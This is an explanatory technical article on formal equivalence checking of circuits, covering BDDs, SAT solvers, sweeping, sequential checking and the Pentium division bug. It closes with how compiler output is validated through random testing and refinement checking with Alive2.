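The new term is 1 only when a and b are both 1, and the selector outputs 1 in that case anyway. Engineers sometimes add it because it keeps the output steady while s changes.

To compare the circuits, a checker connects their matching inputs, so that both receive the same s, a and b. It then feeds the two outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ:

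m = y XOR z

Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. If the designs have several outputs, each pair of corresponding outputs gets its own XOR gate, and an OR gate combines the results. The designs are equivalent exactly when no input makes m equal to 1.

One way to prove this is Shannon's expansion, which splits a formula f on one of its inputs, x:

f = (x AND f₁) OR (NOT x AND f₀)

Here f₁ is f with x set to 1, and f₀ is f with x set to 0. (The expansion is itself a selector, with x in the place of s.) Two formulas are equal if they match in both halves. Splitting on s gives two cases:

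- If s is 1, y is a, and z is a OR (a AND b), which is also a.
- If s is 0, y is b, and z is b OR (a AND b), which is also b.

The miter outputs 0 in both cases, which between them cover all eight inputs, so the circuits are equivalent.

Now suppose that someone leaves out the NOT:

```
w = (s AND a) OR (s AND b)
```

When s is 0, y equals b but w is always 0, so the outputs differ when b is 1, whatever the value of a. An engineer can apply this counterexample to both circuits and trace the wrong value back to the missing NOT.

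According to Darringer and colleagues, IBM's SAS checked the 3081's gates using Shannon's expansion, which splits a formula into cases by the values of its inputs. A formula with n inputs can split into as many as 2ⁿ cases, so large circuits need a more efficient method.

### Decision diagrams and satisfiability solvers

A binary decision diagram stores the splits as a graph. Each node tests one input and has one exit for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in the answer 0 or 1. The program tests the inputs in a fixed order, merges identical nodes and removes tests that make no difference. Each function then has only one possible diagram, so two circuits are equivalent if their diagrams are identical.

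If s is tested first, the selector's diagram has three nodes. The first leads to a test of a if s is 1, or of b if s is 0. The version with the extra term produces the same diagram. The faulty circuit produces a different one, in which s = 0 leads straight to the answer 0.

The order of the inputs affects the diagram's size. If a and b come before s, the selector needs five nodes instead of three. Hu points out in *High-Level vs. RTL Combinational Equivalence* that the diagrams for industrial circuits can become too large to build.

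A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, needs much less memory because it works from a list of constraints. For the first two circuits, the list gives every wire a name:

```
p = s AND a
q = NOT s AND b
r = a AND b
y = p OR q
z = p OR q OR r
```

The solver looks for values that satisfy all five lines and also make y and z differ. Suppose it tries y = 1 and z = 0. Then p and q must be 0, which makes y 0 and contradicts y = 1.

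The only other possibility is y = 0 and z = 1. Then p and q are 0, so r must be 1, which means a and b are both 1. Because a is 1 and p is 0, s must be 0, but because b is 1 and q is 0, s must also be 1. No value of s fits, so the circuits are equivalent.

For the faulty circuit, the solver can try y = 1 and w = 0. This leads to s = 0 and b = 1 without a contradiction, so the solver returns these values as a counterexample.

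On larger problems, the solver has to guess many values and go back when a guess fails. Modern solvers record the combination of values behind each failure so they don't try it again. Extra constraints can also help. *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, by Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, describes adding the rule "if a and b are both 1, the output is 1" for every selector in a circuit. The rule is logically redundant, like the extra term in z, but it lets the solver work out the output without guessing s.

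Solvers can also log the steps of a proof so that a separate program can check them. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, a 2026 paper, describes solvers specialised for circuit equivalence that log their proofs this way and return "unknown" when a problem exceeds their limits.

All known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Comparing two circuits without storage is coNP-complete. A program can quickly check a counterexample by running both circuits on it, but there may be no short proof that none exists. The problem is also at least as hard as any other whose counterexamples are quick to check. Mishchenko and colleagues warned in 2006 that, contrary to common belief, equivalence checking was not a solved problem, because existing methods kept failing on larger circuits and new uses.

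### Why most synthesised circuits are manageable

Engineers usually compare two related circuits. Each small change that a tool like IBM's LSS makes leaves most of the wires computing the same thing as before, so the two halves of a miter have many internal signals in common. A checker can prove these signals equal first, which leaves much less to prove at the outputs. Berman and Trevillyan, who had both worked on synthesis at IBM, first proposed this.

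Some matches are easy to find. Checkers often convert both circuits into AND gates and inverters, and before adding each gate, they search a table for one with the same inputs. In the miter for y and z, `s AND a` and `NOT s AND b` both appear in both circuits, so the checker stores each only once.

Sweeping finds signals that are equal but built differently. The checker first simulates both circuits on a few hundred or thousand random inputs and groups the wires whose values always matched. These are only candidates, because two wires that differ on one input in a million will usually match in simulation. Starting near the inputs, the checker builds a small miter for each candidate pair and tries to prove the two wires equal with a SAT solver or decision diagrams. If it succeeds, it merges them, which simplifies everything that depends on them. If it finds a counterexample, it simulates that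 input too, which may separate other pairs.

Mishchenko and colleagues also simulated inputs that differed from a counterexample in a single bit. On four circuits, this cut the number of failed proof attempts by 45% and the solver's running time by 35%. They could only speculate about why it worked.

Sweeping can greatly reduce the work a SAT solver has to do. *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) describes one pair of outputs with 97 inputs, 1,322 gates in the specification and 2,782 in the implementation. Without sweeping, the solver would have had to undo its guesses about 2.4 million times. After a light sweep with diagrams of at most 16 nodes, it had to do so only 87 times. The full method compared most of 488 microprocessor circuits, some with 100,000 gates, in at most a few tens of seconds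 each.

Mishchenko and colleagues tested their checker on 18 miters of 33,543 to 223,480 AND gates. On a laptop, it solved each one in 11 to 93 seconds, while a SAT solver alone failed on 14 of them in half an hour. The test probably favoured their checker, because they had chosen the size of each miter so that the checker would take about a minute to solve it. The checker also solved each of 16 industrial circuits in under two minutes. The SAT solver alone failed on ten of these but was faster than the checker on five.

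### Cut points and false alarms

Once a checker has proved two internal wires equal, it can merge them, discard the logic that drives them, and treat the merged wire as a new input. Hu calls these cut points the "major practical breakthrough" in comparing circuits, because they break one large proof into several small ones.

Cutting can also cause false alarms. The selector and its version with the extra term both contain p and q, so a checker might cut there. It then has to compare these two formulas, with p, q, a and b as independent inputs:

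```
y = p OR q
z = p OR q OR (a AND b)
```

They differ when p and q are 0 and a and b are 1. But this can't happen in the real circuits. If a and b are both 1, then p equals s and q equals NOT s, so one of them must be 1. The cut removed s, which connected p and q. To rule out this case, the checker has to put the original formulas for p and q back.

With SAS, designers chose the cut points themselves. Verity, which IBM developed in the 1990s for transistor circuits designed by hand, chose them automatically. Kuehlmann and Krohm (2000) describe the tradeoff in *Method for performing functional comparison of combinational circuits*, a patent on one of Verity's methods. Too few cuts make the decision diagrams too large, but too many make false alarms more likely, and putting the original formulas back can make the diagrams just as large.

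They solved this by building several overlapping sets of diagrams from different cuts and always working on the smallest diagram next, a method they had first published in *Equivalence Checking Using Cuts and Heaps* (1997). If the diagrams grew past a size limit, Verity switched to another method. It also simulated 32 random inputs at the start, which caught most of the outputs that really were wrong.

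Kuehlmann and Krohm tested the idea on about 300 circuits from three families of IBM processors. In about 80% of the circuits, more than 80% of the internal points had an equivalent in the other version. Diagrams of 32 nodes or fewer were enough for 91% of the comparisons, and only 3.8% needed more than 32,768 nodes.

### Why multipliers are still hard

Kuehlmann and Krohm's results also show that a circuit's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. On a 1990s workstation, Verity compared two versions of a microprocessor with just over a million gates in 30 minutes, but took 57 minutes to compare two versions of a multiplier with 28,432 gates. The two versions of the microprocessor had very similar structures, while the multiplier's two versions, one made of gates and the other of hand-designed transistors, were less alike.

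Two correct multipliers may have few internal signals in common, because a multiplier adds up many partial products and designers can group these additions in many ways. Regrouping additions can change the intermediate results without changing the total. For example, (1 + 2) + 3 and 1 + (2 + 3) both equal 6, but the first has an intermediate result of 3 and the second has 5.

Multipliers also contain long chains of XOR gates, because adding binary digits uses XOR. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 and a solver can ignore the other input. An XOR gate's output always depends on both inputs, so the solver has to go through far more combinations.

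Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, report that modern SAT solvers could not prove the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers equal in 12 hours. Another method, exact probability-based simulation, did it in four minutes. It tries every input at once, by giving each wire a string of bits with one bit for every input combination. For the selector, the strings have eight bits:

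```
s             = 01010101
a             = 00110011
b             = 00001111
s AND a       = 00010001
NOT s AND b   = 00001010
y             = 00011011
z             = 00011011
w             = 00010101
```

The strings for y and z are identical, which proves the circuits equivalent, while the string for w differs. (The method gets its name from the probability you get by reading a string as a binary number and dividing it by 255.) Computers can process such strings very quickly, but each extra input doubles their length. Each wire needs about half a gigabyte with 32 inputs and would need more than two million terabytes with 64. Chen and colleagues reduced the memory by processing the strings in blocks, but each extra input still doubles the work.

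They compared the two methods on pairs of internal wires from one industrial circuit, with a limit of one hour for each pair. These are five of the pairs:

| Gates | Inputs | SAT solver | Exact simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 | 32 | under 0.01 s | 9.67 s |
| 807 | 26 | 903.51 s | 0.65 s |
| 950 | 28 | over 1 hour | 2.94 s |
| 2,262 | 32 | over 1 hour | 132.24 s |
| 4,280 | 96 | under 0.01 s | over 1 hour |

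The SAT solver proved the largest pair equivalent almost instantly but couldn't do the same for a pair with 950 gates. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how densely XOR chains occur. Their checker measures this density for each pair and uses it to choose a method. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, it solved 23 more than the standard checker in ABC, the public program that Mishchenko and colleagues had used for their own checker. It was more than 100 times faster on 30% of the circuits. It was designed for arithmetic circuits like these, so its advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary logic.

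Other methods try to make the two circuits more alike before comparing them. *ReVEAL* (2025) uses machine learning to identify a multiplier's design, then compares the multiplier with a proven one of the same design. A wrong guess may leave the checker with two dissimilar circuits, but it can't make a faulty multiplier pass, because the checker still has to prove the two equal. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) rewrites the miter into a more symmetrical form with simpler XOR logic, and reports that this made several kinds of solver faster.

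### Matching registers

The circuits so far have had no memory, but real chips store values in registers. The usual way to compare two designs with registers is combinational equivalence checking, which deals with one clock tick at a time. The checker pairs each register in one design with a register in the other and cuts both designs at the registers. It treats the value leaving a register as an input and the value entering it as an output to compare.

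Checking one tick is enough. If paired registers start with equal values, and the checker has proved that equal values before a tick always lead to equal values after it, then the registers and outputs stay equal forever.

Cutting at registers can cause false alarms too, as Paruthi, in *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification*, notes. Suppose two designs both keep s in one register and its opposite in another, called t. They select between a and b in slightly different ways:

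```
(s AND a) OR (t AND b)
(s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b)
```

The two are equal as long as t is the opposite of s. But a checker that treats the registers as independent inputs will also try s = 0 and t = 0, and will report a difference when b is 1. To prevent this, an engineer can add a constraint that s and t are always opposite.

A false constraint could hide a real fault, so the constraints need checking too. Darringer and colleagues describe how Verity did this. IBM's engineers often simplified a block of circuitry by relying on facts about its inputs. Verity assumed these facts when it checked the block that received the signals, and had to prove them when it checked the block that produced them. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. For example, if one block sent s and t to another, Verity could assume that s and t were opposite when checking the second block only if it also proved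 this when checking the first.

Verity also had to work out what the transistors did before it could compare them with the RTL. In the twelve-transistor selector, for example, both branches might be active at once and drive their shared wire to opposite values, or neither might be active, leaving the wire with no definite value. Verity checked for both faults throughout a chip. For the million-gate microprocessor, it made 687,792 of these checks and 93,236 logic comparisons.

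Hu considers combinational checking one of the biggest successes of formal verification because it completely replaced the slow simulations of gates used to compare them with the RTL.

### When the registers don't match

Some improvements to a chip change the registers themselves. Suppose a circuit stores a and b in two registers and computes `a AND b` from the stored values. To shorten the path after the registers, an engineer might compute `a AND b` first and store only the result. The output stays the same, but the circuit now has one register instead of two.

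*RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) describes similar changes to Intel's graphics chips. Engineers moved logic from one side of a register to the other to fix slow paths, or stopped the clock in idle parts of the chip to save power. Combinational checking often can't handle such changes, so the engineers used sequential equivalence checking, which compares the outputs over any number of clock ticks.

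The starting values now matter. In the AND example, if the two registers start at 1 and the single register starts at 0, the outputs differ until the first tick. According to *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations*, by Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues, IBM's checker, SixthSense, starts from the state the chip is in after a reset.

Sequential checking is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One difficulty is that a counterexample can be extremely long. For example, suppose two 100-bit counters start at 0 and give different outputs only when every bit is 1. They agree for the first 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 ticks, which would take about 4 × 10¹³ years at a billion ticks per second. If the registers match, a combinational checker finds the difference easily,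 because it can start with every bit at 1. A sequential checker has to determine which states the counters can reach.

SixthSense avoided much of this by guessing which signals were equal at every tick, using simulation and other clues. It assumed the guesses were right, then tried to prove them. If one failed, SixthSense dropped it and tried again. Each dropped guess made the others harder to prove, which could cause the whole proof to fail. SixthSense therefore combined many proof methods, sometimes dozens for one problem.

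IBM's engineers redesigned the part of a processor that handles instructions, reducing it from 132,081 registers to 109,493. In one test, SixthSense proved the two versions equivalent in 40 minutes. Proving the same for a redesigned 64-bit multiplier, which went from 1,623 registers to 2,145, took just over six hours.

*Exhaustive Equivalence Checking on AMD's Next Generation Microprocessor Core*, a paper on the chip codenamed Bulldozer, calls sequential checking impractical for a processor that large. AMD used combinational checking instead.

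Sequential checking saved a lot of work even when engineers used it on only parts of a chip. Without it, engineers who changed the registers had to repeat their earlier tests, which was slow and could still miss faults. Baumgartner and colleagues say that teams sometimes kept a worse design to avoid that risk. At Intel, proving a set of arithmetic operations correct from scratch had taken three to five days. According to KiranKumar and colleagues, comparing a new version with one that Intel had already proved correct took less than an hour on a single machine.

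### Comparing a circuit with a program

The reference can also be more abstract than RTL. Hu describes how to compare a circuit with a C program. The checker runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, turns it into a circuit, and compares that with the circuit being checked.

Branching makes programs harder to check. Hu's example program compares seven numbers with a given one, one at a time, and counts the matches. Each number either matches or doesn't, so there are 2⁷ = 128 paths through the program. Random simulation is also less useful for finding cut points, because each run follows only one path.

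Cut points still help if the checker can find them. Hu and colleagues compared a program and a circuit that both find where each instruction begins and ends in an Intel processor. The program reads the instructions in order, while the circuit tries every possible starting position at once and then picks the right ones. The checker ran out of memory on the larger versions without cut points, but took 17 seconds on the largest with them.

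For some pairs, it isn't clear what "equivalent" should mean. Hu gives the example of an ideal mathematical algorithm for processing a signal and a chip that only approximates it. Engineers may have judged the chip "good enough" by testing it with people. Its outputs differ from the algorithm's by design, so a checker that looks for any difference will always find one.

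## What does a proof of equivalence leave unchecked?

A proof of equivalence shows that two models of a circuit behave the same way under the assumptions the engineers gave the checker. The chip can still be wrong if the reference was wrong, the models left something out, an assumption was false, or the checker or its models had a fault. In the best-known case, Intel proved that the hand-drawn circuits of its 1993 Pentium processor matched their RTL, but the chip still got some divisions wrong.

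### The Pentium's proofs and its division fault

The mistyped selector passed its check because the reference contained the same mistake. The Pentium's mistake probably passed for the same reason, though it was much harder to see.

According to Gelsinger and colleagues, Intel replaced the slow simulations of its hand-drawn circuits with Schematic Formal Verification, a method the engineer Gadi Singer developed for the Pentium. One program derived logical formulas from the transistor drawings, and another put the formulas and the RTL into a standard form and compared them. Engineers no longer had to write tests for this step.

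The Pentium also had a new way of dividing. The 486 had found one bit of the answer per step, while the Pentium used a method called SRT to find two. Each step starts with a remainder p and a divisor d, scaled to lie between 1 and 2. The divider picks a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and calculates the next remainder:

p′ = 4 × (p − q × d)

Because digits can be negative, a later digit can make up for one that was slightly too high. This works as long as p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3.

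The divider looks up q in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of p and d. Many entries are for combinations that can't occur, and Intel filled these with 0. Five entries that should have been 2 were also 0.

Suppose d is just under 1.125 and p is just under 3, close to its upper limit. The right digit is 2, which makes the next remainder about 4 × (3 − 2.25) = 3, still within the limit. With a digit of 0, the next remainder is about 12, which is too large for later digits to correct.

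A division reaches one of the bad entries only after a run of unlikely intermediate values, which happens for about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* gave an example that anyone could try in a spreadsheet. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give back the first number, but a faulty Pentium returned 4,195,579.

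Intel found the fault in mid-1994 and quietly prepared a corrected chip. That October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, independently found and publicised the fault. Intel at first tried to limit replacements to customers who needed the accuracy. On 20 December, after weeks of criticism, it offered to exchange the chip for any concerned owner (Intel, 1994). Gwennap had expected the earlier, restricted programme to cost less than $10 million. Intel's 1994 annual report recorded a pre-tax charge of $475 million for replacements and write-offs.

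### Where the error arose

Intel attributed the bug to a copying mistake. According to its white paper, engineers calculated the table and then wrote a script to load it into the chip's design, but the script left out a few entries. *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* (Halfhill, 1995) repeated this and added that nobody had compared the result with the original table. Mike Barton of Intel wrote to the magazine that the article was the most accurate he had seen. But he was probably the M. L. Barton who co-wrote the white paper, so his letter isn't independent confirmation.

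The chip itself points to a mathematical mistake. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an engineer's study of the silicon, worked out the table's contents by examining the pattern of transistors in its circuit under a microscope. The table lacked 16 entries, not five, but the divider happened never to reach the other 11. All 16 lay along the table's upper boundary, which closely followed the wrong mathematical line.

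The likely cause is a shortcut in the divider, which adds up only the leading bits of the remainder and so sometimes reads the table one row too low. To allow for this, designers have to move some of the table's boundaries down by a row. The top boundary has to stay where it is, because remainders close to the limit still need the highest row, but in the Pentium the top boundary was one row too low.

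Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected that Intel moved this boundary by mistake. The mistake was easy to make, and Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, notes that a table in a well-known textbook contains the same basic error. A faulty script could have dropped entries anywhere, so the fact that the missing entries fit a known mathematical mistake is strong evidence against simple miscopying. *Intel's $475 million error* suggests that Intel's "script" may have been the program that calculated the table.

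Whether a comparison of the RTL with the circuit could have caught the error depends on where the RTL got its table:

| Where the error arose | Table in the RTL | Table in the circuit | Would the comparison fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calculating the table | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| In a script whose output went into both | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| In a script whose output went only into the circuit | Right | Wrong | Yes |

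The first row is the most likely. The second is also plausible, because Gelsinger and colleagues say engineers on the earlier 80286 loaded the same table codes into both the RTL and the layout. They don't say whether the Pentium's engineers did the same. But they discuss the fault as a problem of verifying the RTL, which also suggests the RTL was wrong.

Another check on the chip had the same weakness. The Pentium contained a circuit that calculated a checksum of every entry in the table to catch manufacturing defects. It could confirm that the table held the values Intel intended, but those values were wrong.

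### Checking against arithmetic

Bryant showed that a different kind of proof would have exposed the error. He didn't have Intel's circuit, so he built one from a model by Tim Coe, an engineer who had worked out the Pentium's method from its wrong answers. Instead of comparing this circuit with another divider, Bryant checked it against two conditions that every step of the division has to meet:

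- The new remainder equals 4 × (p − q × d).
- If the old remainder was between −8d/3 and 8d/3, the new one is too.

If both conditions hold, the error shrinks by a factor of four at each step. After the Pentium's 34 steps, the quotient is off by at most 1/(3 × 2⁶⁵), before rounding.

Bryant's program used decision diagrams to check one step of the division for every possible input in about ten minutes. The check passed with a correct table and failed when he changed the five entries to 0. He estimated that such an analysis would take about a month of one person's time and cost no more than $20,000. He admitted that it is easy to find an error once you know where it is, but argued that the same check would catch many other mistakes in a divider. The check didn't cover rounding or exponents.

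Intel set up a research group for formal verification in early 1995. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a set of slides by an Intel engineer, dates the first complete proof of a floating-point unit to 1997–98. The proof was for the Pentium Pro and came after another bug had turned up in that chip. Intel has used such proofs in production since 1999.

O'Leary gives the example of a circuit that multiplies A by B and adds C. The specification is ordinary arithmetic:

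value(R) = value(A) × value(B) + value(C)

Here value(R) is the number the output bits represent. Proving this in one step is too hard, so Intel's engineers divide the circuit into parts. They run each part on symbols instead of numbers, which covers all inputs at once, and prove that it matches a formula for its bits. A theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical reasoning, then connects these formulas to arithmetic. For example, it proves once that the bit-by-bit formula for addition adds two numbers. It also checks that the parts together give the required result, so nobody has to trust a hand-written argument that they do.

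*Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design* (Jones, O'Leary and Seger, 2001) describes using a similar combination on an adder that had to follow the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. By 2016, Intel had specifications for more than 3,500 operations. *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (Kaivola and Bar Kama, 2022) reports that running circuits on symbols had been the main method of formal verification for Intel's Core execution engines for over twenty years.

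### What the models leave out

An equivalence proof checks a design only against the behaviour its reference describes, even when the reference is correct. RTL describes the values that signals settle to, so a proof against it doesn't check the values they take before settling.

The selector can briefly give a wrong output although its formula is right. Suppose a and b are both 1, s changes from 1 to 0, and every gate takes 50 picoseconds to respond:

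| Time (ps) | s | s AND a | NOT s | NOT s AND b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output y should stay at 1 but drops to 0 for 50 picoseconds. The extra term `a AND b` prevents this because it stays at 1 throughout. But the versions with and without the term are logically equal, so a synthesis tool may remove it to save space, and an equivalence checker will pass the result. The drop is harmless if y feeds an ordinary storage element that updates only at the next clock tick, but if y is used as a clock, the drop can make a storage element change at the wrong moment.

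Electrical faults are also outside the model. Some early 386 processors got 32-bit multiplications wrong at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, the layout didn't leave enough electrical margin for the worst case. Intel stamped the faulty chips "16 BIT S/W ONLY" and sold them.

### Assumptions that people supply

Designers often tell their tools that some cases don't matter. In this line of RTL, `1'bx` means that either 0 or 1 will do:

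```
assign y = valid ? a : 1'bx;
```

A synthesis tool can replace the whole line with a wire from a to y. A checker that allows for the "don't care" will pass this change, because y is correct whenever `valid` is 1. But the chip may fail if another part of it uses y when `valid` is 0.

The Pentium's designers seem to have made this kind of mistake by assuming that the divider couldn't reach some table entries that it could. Pratt points out that testing is a poor defence here, because people don't write tests for cases they believe are impossible. Intel's correction removed the need for the assumption by putting 2 in all the unused entries, which Bryant's analysis shows is safe whether or not the divider can reach them. This also simplified the table's pattern, so its circuit needed 74 rows instead of 112.

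Synthesis directives can cause similar trouble. In WPI's example from the first section, where the code didn't cover the input 00, an engineer could have added a comment with the directive `full_case`, which tells the tool that the listed cases are the only ones that matter. The tool then leaves out the unwanted storage element and picks whichever output for 00 needs the least logic. A simulator ignores the comment and holds the previous output when the input is 00, so the chip may behave differently from the simulation the engineer tested.

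OneSpin's *ASIC synthesis verification from RTL code to final netlist* describes a communications chip in which a wrong `full_case` directive would have forced a redesign. In another case, a mismatch between simulation and synthesis led a processor supplier to remove "don't care" values from its design. OneSpin sells the checker that found both problems and doesn't name the chips, but both kinds of problem are familiar.

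Besides input constraints, such as the one on s and t in the previous section, people supply assumptions about timing and power. Engineers can tell a timing program to ignore a path or allow it two clock ticks instead of one. If they are wrong about the path, the chip may fail even though it passes both the timing check and the equivalence check.

A chip's power settings are usually in a separate file, which lists the blocks that can switch off and sets the value their outputs should hold while they are off. If the file specifies 0 where a neighbouring block needs 1, an equivalence check that treats the file as correct won't find the mistake.

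### Faults in the checker and its models

A checker that compares RTL with a netlist usually relies on the cell library's description of what each cell does and doesn't check the cell's internals. If the library swapped the selector's two data inputs, the checker could pass a chip that selects b instead of a, even if the RTL is correct.

Lee, Bak and colleagues warn in *Low-Power Validation Framework for Standard Cell Library* that most chip designers assume the library is right and may have to start again if it isn't. An earlier checking method at Samsung, where they work, relied on a spreadsheet filled in by hand, so people could enter wrong values or forget a cell. The new method takes this information from the published data sheets. It then uses equivalence checking in reverse, treating the test design and its power file as correct to find faults in the library.

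The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, including the reference, the assumptions, the cell descriptions and the checker. Even if a second program has checked the solver's logged proof, the solver may have received the wrong problem. Bryant's check had this weakness too. He had to build a checking circuit of about 4,300 gates for a divider step of about 1,100, and he had no reliable way to verify it. He argued that it was still useful because its design was simpler than the divider's and very different from it, which makes matching mistakes unlikely.

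For the same reason, a checker shouldn't depend on the tool it checks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Your FPGA Synthesis Flow Requires Verification*, an article that promotes OneSpin's product, says a checker should work without hints from the synthesis tool. Intel's Pentium check reused synthesis software, but people had drawn the circuits it checked, so a fault in the software could have hidden a mistake in the drawings but couldn't have put one there.

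### Separate checks for separate gaps

Engineers don't expect an equivalence checker to find all these problems. They use timing analysis to check speed, other programs to look for bad directives and constraints, and simulation and property proofs to find mistakes in the RTL. O'Leary lists separate formal tools at Intel for equivalence, arithmetic, general properties of RTL, and the protocols that keep memory consistent.

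A narrow check is useful partly because engineers know what it covers. Once they prove that the gates match the RTL, they can look for design mistakes in the RTL alone.

The arrangement works only if someone covers each gap. Intel checked the Pentium's circuits and its manufactured tables, but those checks didn't establish that the table was mathematically right. Pratt thought that proofs checked by hand could even do harm by making people feel that a machine-checked proof would add little.

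Proofs also take effort, so engineers have to choose where to use them. Bryant suggested choosing parts of a design that have a clear specification, that existing tools can handle, and that may contain errors too subtle for simulation to find. Floating-point arithmetic meets all three conditions. *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* describes how engineers from Arm and Mentor checked multiplication, division and square-root circuits against a reference model.

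Most of a processor is harder to specify than its arithmetic. O'Leary says people still describe what they want from the rest in English text, tables, diagrams and pseudo-code. Engineers also have to model how neighbouring blocks behave, and he says this work limits how widely they use formal methods.

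## What makes a compiler's output trustworthy?

Chip designers compare every netlist with its RTL before they pay for masks. Programmers rarely compare a compiled program with its source, although compilers do make mistakes. GCC is one of the most widely used C compilers, and the version that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 mistranslated a function containing these lines:

```
signed char x = 1;
unsigned char y = 255;
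return x > y;
```

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 compiler bugs over three years. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they present as typical a bug in a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The function should return 0, but the compiled version returned 1. The compiler had probably confused 255 with −1, which has the same pattern in eight bits.

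Early FORTRAN users learned to trust their compiler by seeing that the programs it produced worked. Computer scientists now have better grounds for trust because they can test a compiler on huge numbers of programs, check each translation separately, or prove once that the compiler always translates correctly.

### Random programs and majority votes

Yang and colleagues found their bugs with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance. If two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three or more, the one that differs from the rest is probably wrong. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables, so a wrong value in any of them usually changes the output.

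The hard part of building Csmith was making it generate random programs with only one correct output. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which the compiled program may do anything. It also has 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler can choose between several options. A program that contains either could produce different outputs under two correct compilers. Csmith therefore analyses code as it generates it and discards anything unsafe. For example, it drops `p + func()` if `func` might change `p`, because the result would depend on which side the computer evaluates first.

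Every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, a set of compiler components that many languages share. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to delay a release.

The developers fixed most of these bugs. Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through a series of GCC and LLVM releases and found that both compilers had become at least a thousand times less likely to crash. The improvement for ordinary programs was probably smaller, because the developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith's programs trigger.

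Compiling the random programs ran hardly any compiler code that the existing tests didn't already run, so many of the bugs were probably in code that the tests had run, but only with inputs that happened to work.

Voting among compilers fails if they all make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, though they admit they would have missed a case where all of them did.

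Eline (2026) argues in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that people trust the major compilers, although none of them is formally verified, because developers can trace a reported bug to the faulty code, fix it and add a test that stops it from coming back. IBM's correction cards for FORTRAN were an early version of this process.

### Checking each translation

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed a different approach, translation validation, in 1998. After each compilation, a separate program compares the output with the source, much as an equivalence checker compares a netlist with RTL. Users then don't have to trust the compiler itself, however complicated it is. George Necula applied the idea to GCC in 2000.

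For programs, exact equivalence is too strict a test. Suppose `g` prints G, `h` prints H, and a C program contains this call:

```
f(g(), h());
```

C doesn't specify which of a function's arguments the computer evaluates first. If one argument prints G and the other prints H, the program may print GH or HG. The compiled program might always print GH, which is a correct translation even though the source also allows HG.

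The right relation is refinement. A compiled program refines its source if, for every input,

behaviours of the compiled program ⊆ behaviours the source allows

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Here the left side is {GH} and the right side is {GH, HG}. If the source's behaviour is undefined for some input, the right side contains every possible behaviour, so the compiled program can do anything.

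Compilers use this freedom to make programs faster. According to Yang and colleagues, GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all replaced the test `x + 1 > x` with the constant 1. For a 32-bit signed integer, the two versions compare as follows:

| x | What the source allows | What the optimised version does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2,147,483,647 | Gives 1 | Gives 1 |
| 2,147,483,647 | Anything, because x + 1 overflows | Gives 1 |

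On most processors, adding 1 to the largest integer produces the smallest one, so a literal translation would give 0 in the second row. A checker that required the optimised code to match that translation would reject the optimisation, but a refinement checker accepts it because 1 is one of the permitted results.

If the source gives 1 for every x, a compiler can't replace it with a test that is undefined for one of them, because that would add possible behaviours. A correct compiler step may remove possible behaviours but not add any, so a chain of correct steps is also correct.

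The "don't care" values in the previous section work the same way. A wire from a to y refines `valid ? a : 1'bx`, although the two aren't equal.

*Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, describes Alive2, a refinement checker for LLVM. Alive2 takes a function before and after optimisation, written in LLVM's intermediate language, and passes the comparison to a solver. The solver either proves that the new version refines the original or returns inputs for which it doesn't. In one example, the original divides x by y, and the new version does the same except that it returns 8888 when y is 0. Alive2 accepts the change because division by zero is undefined in LLVM. With the two functions swapped, it rejects the change and gives y = 0 as the counterexample.

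Lopes and Regehr ran Alive2 on LLVM's roughly 22,000 test files and found 27 bugs, even though LLVM was passing all the tests. Many of the tests were too crude. For example, a test might check that the compiler had replaced a division by a power of two with a shift, which moves a number's bits to the right and is faster. But a plain shift turns −7 / 2 into −4, while C requires −3. A test that only checks for a shift instruction would miss this mistake, but Alive2 would report it.

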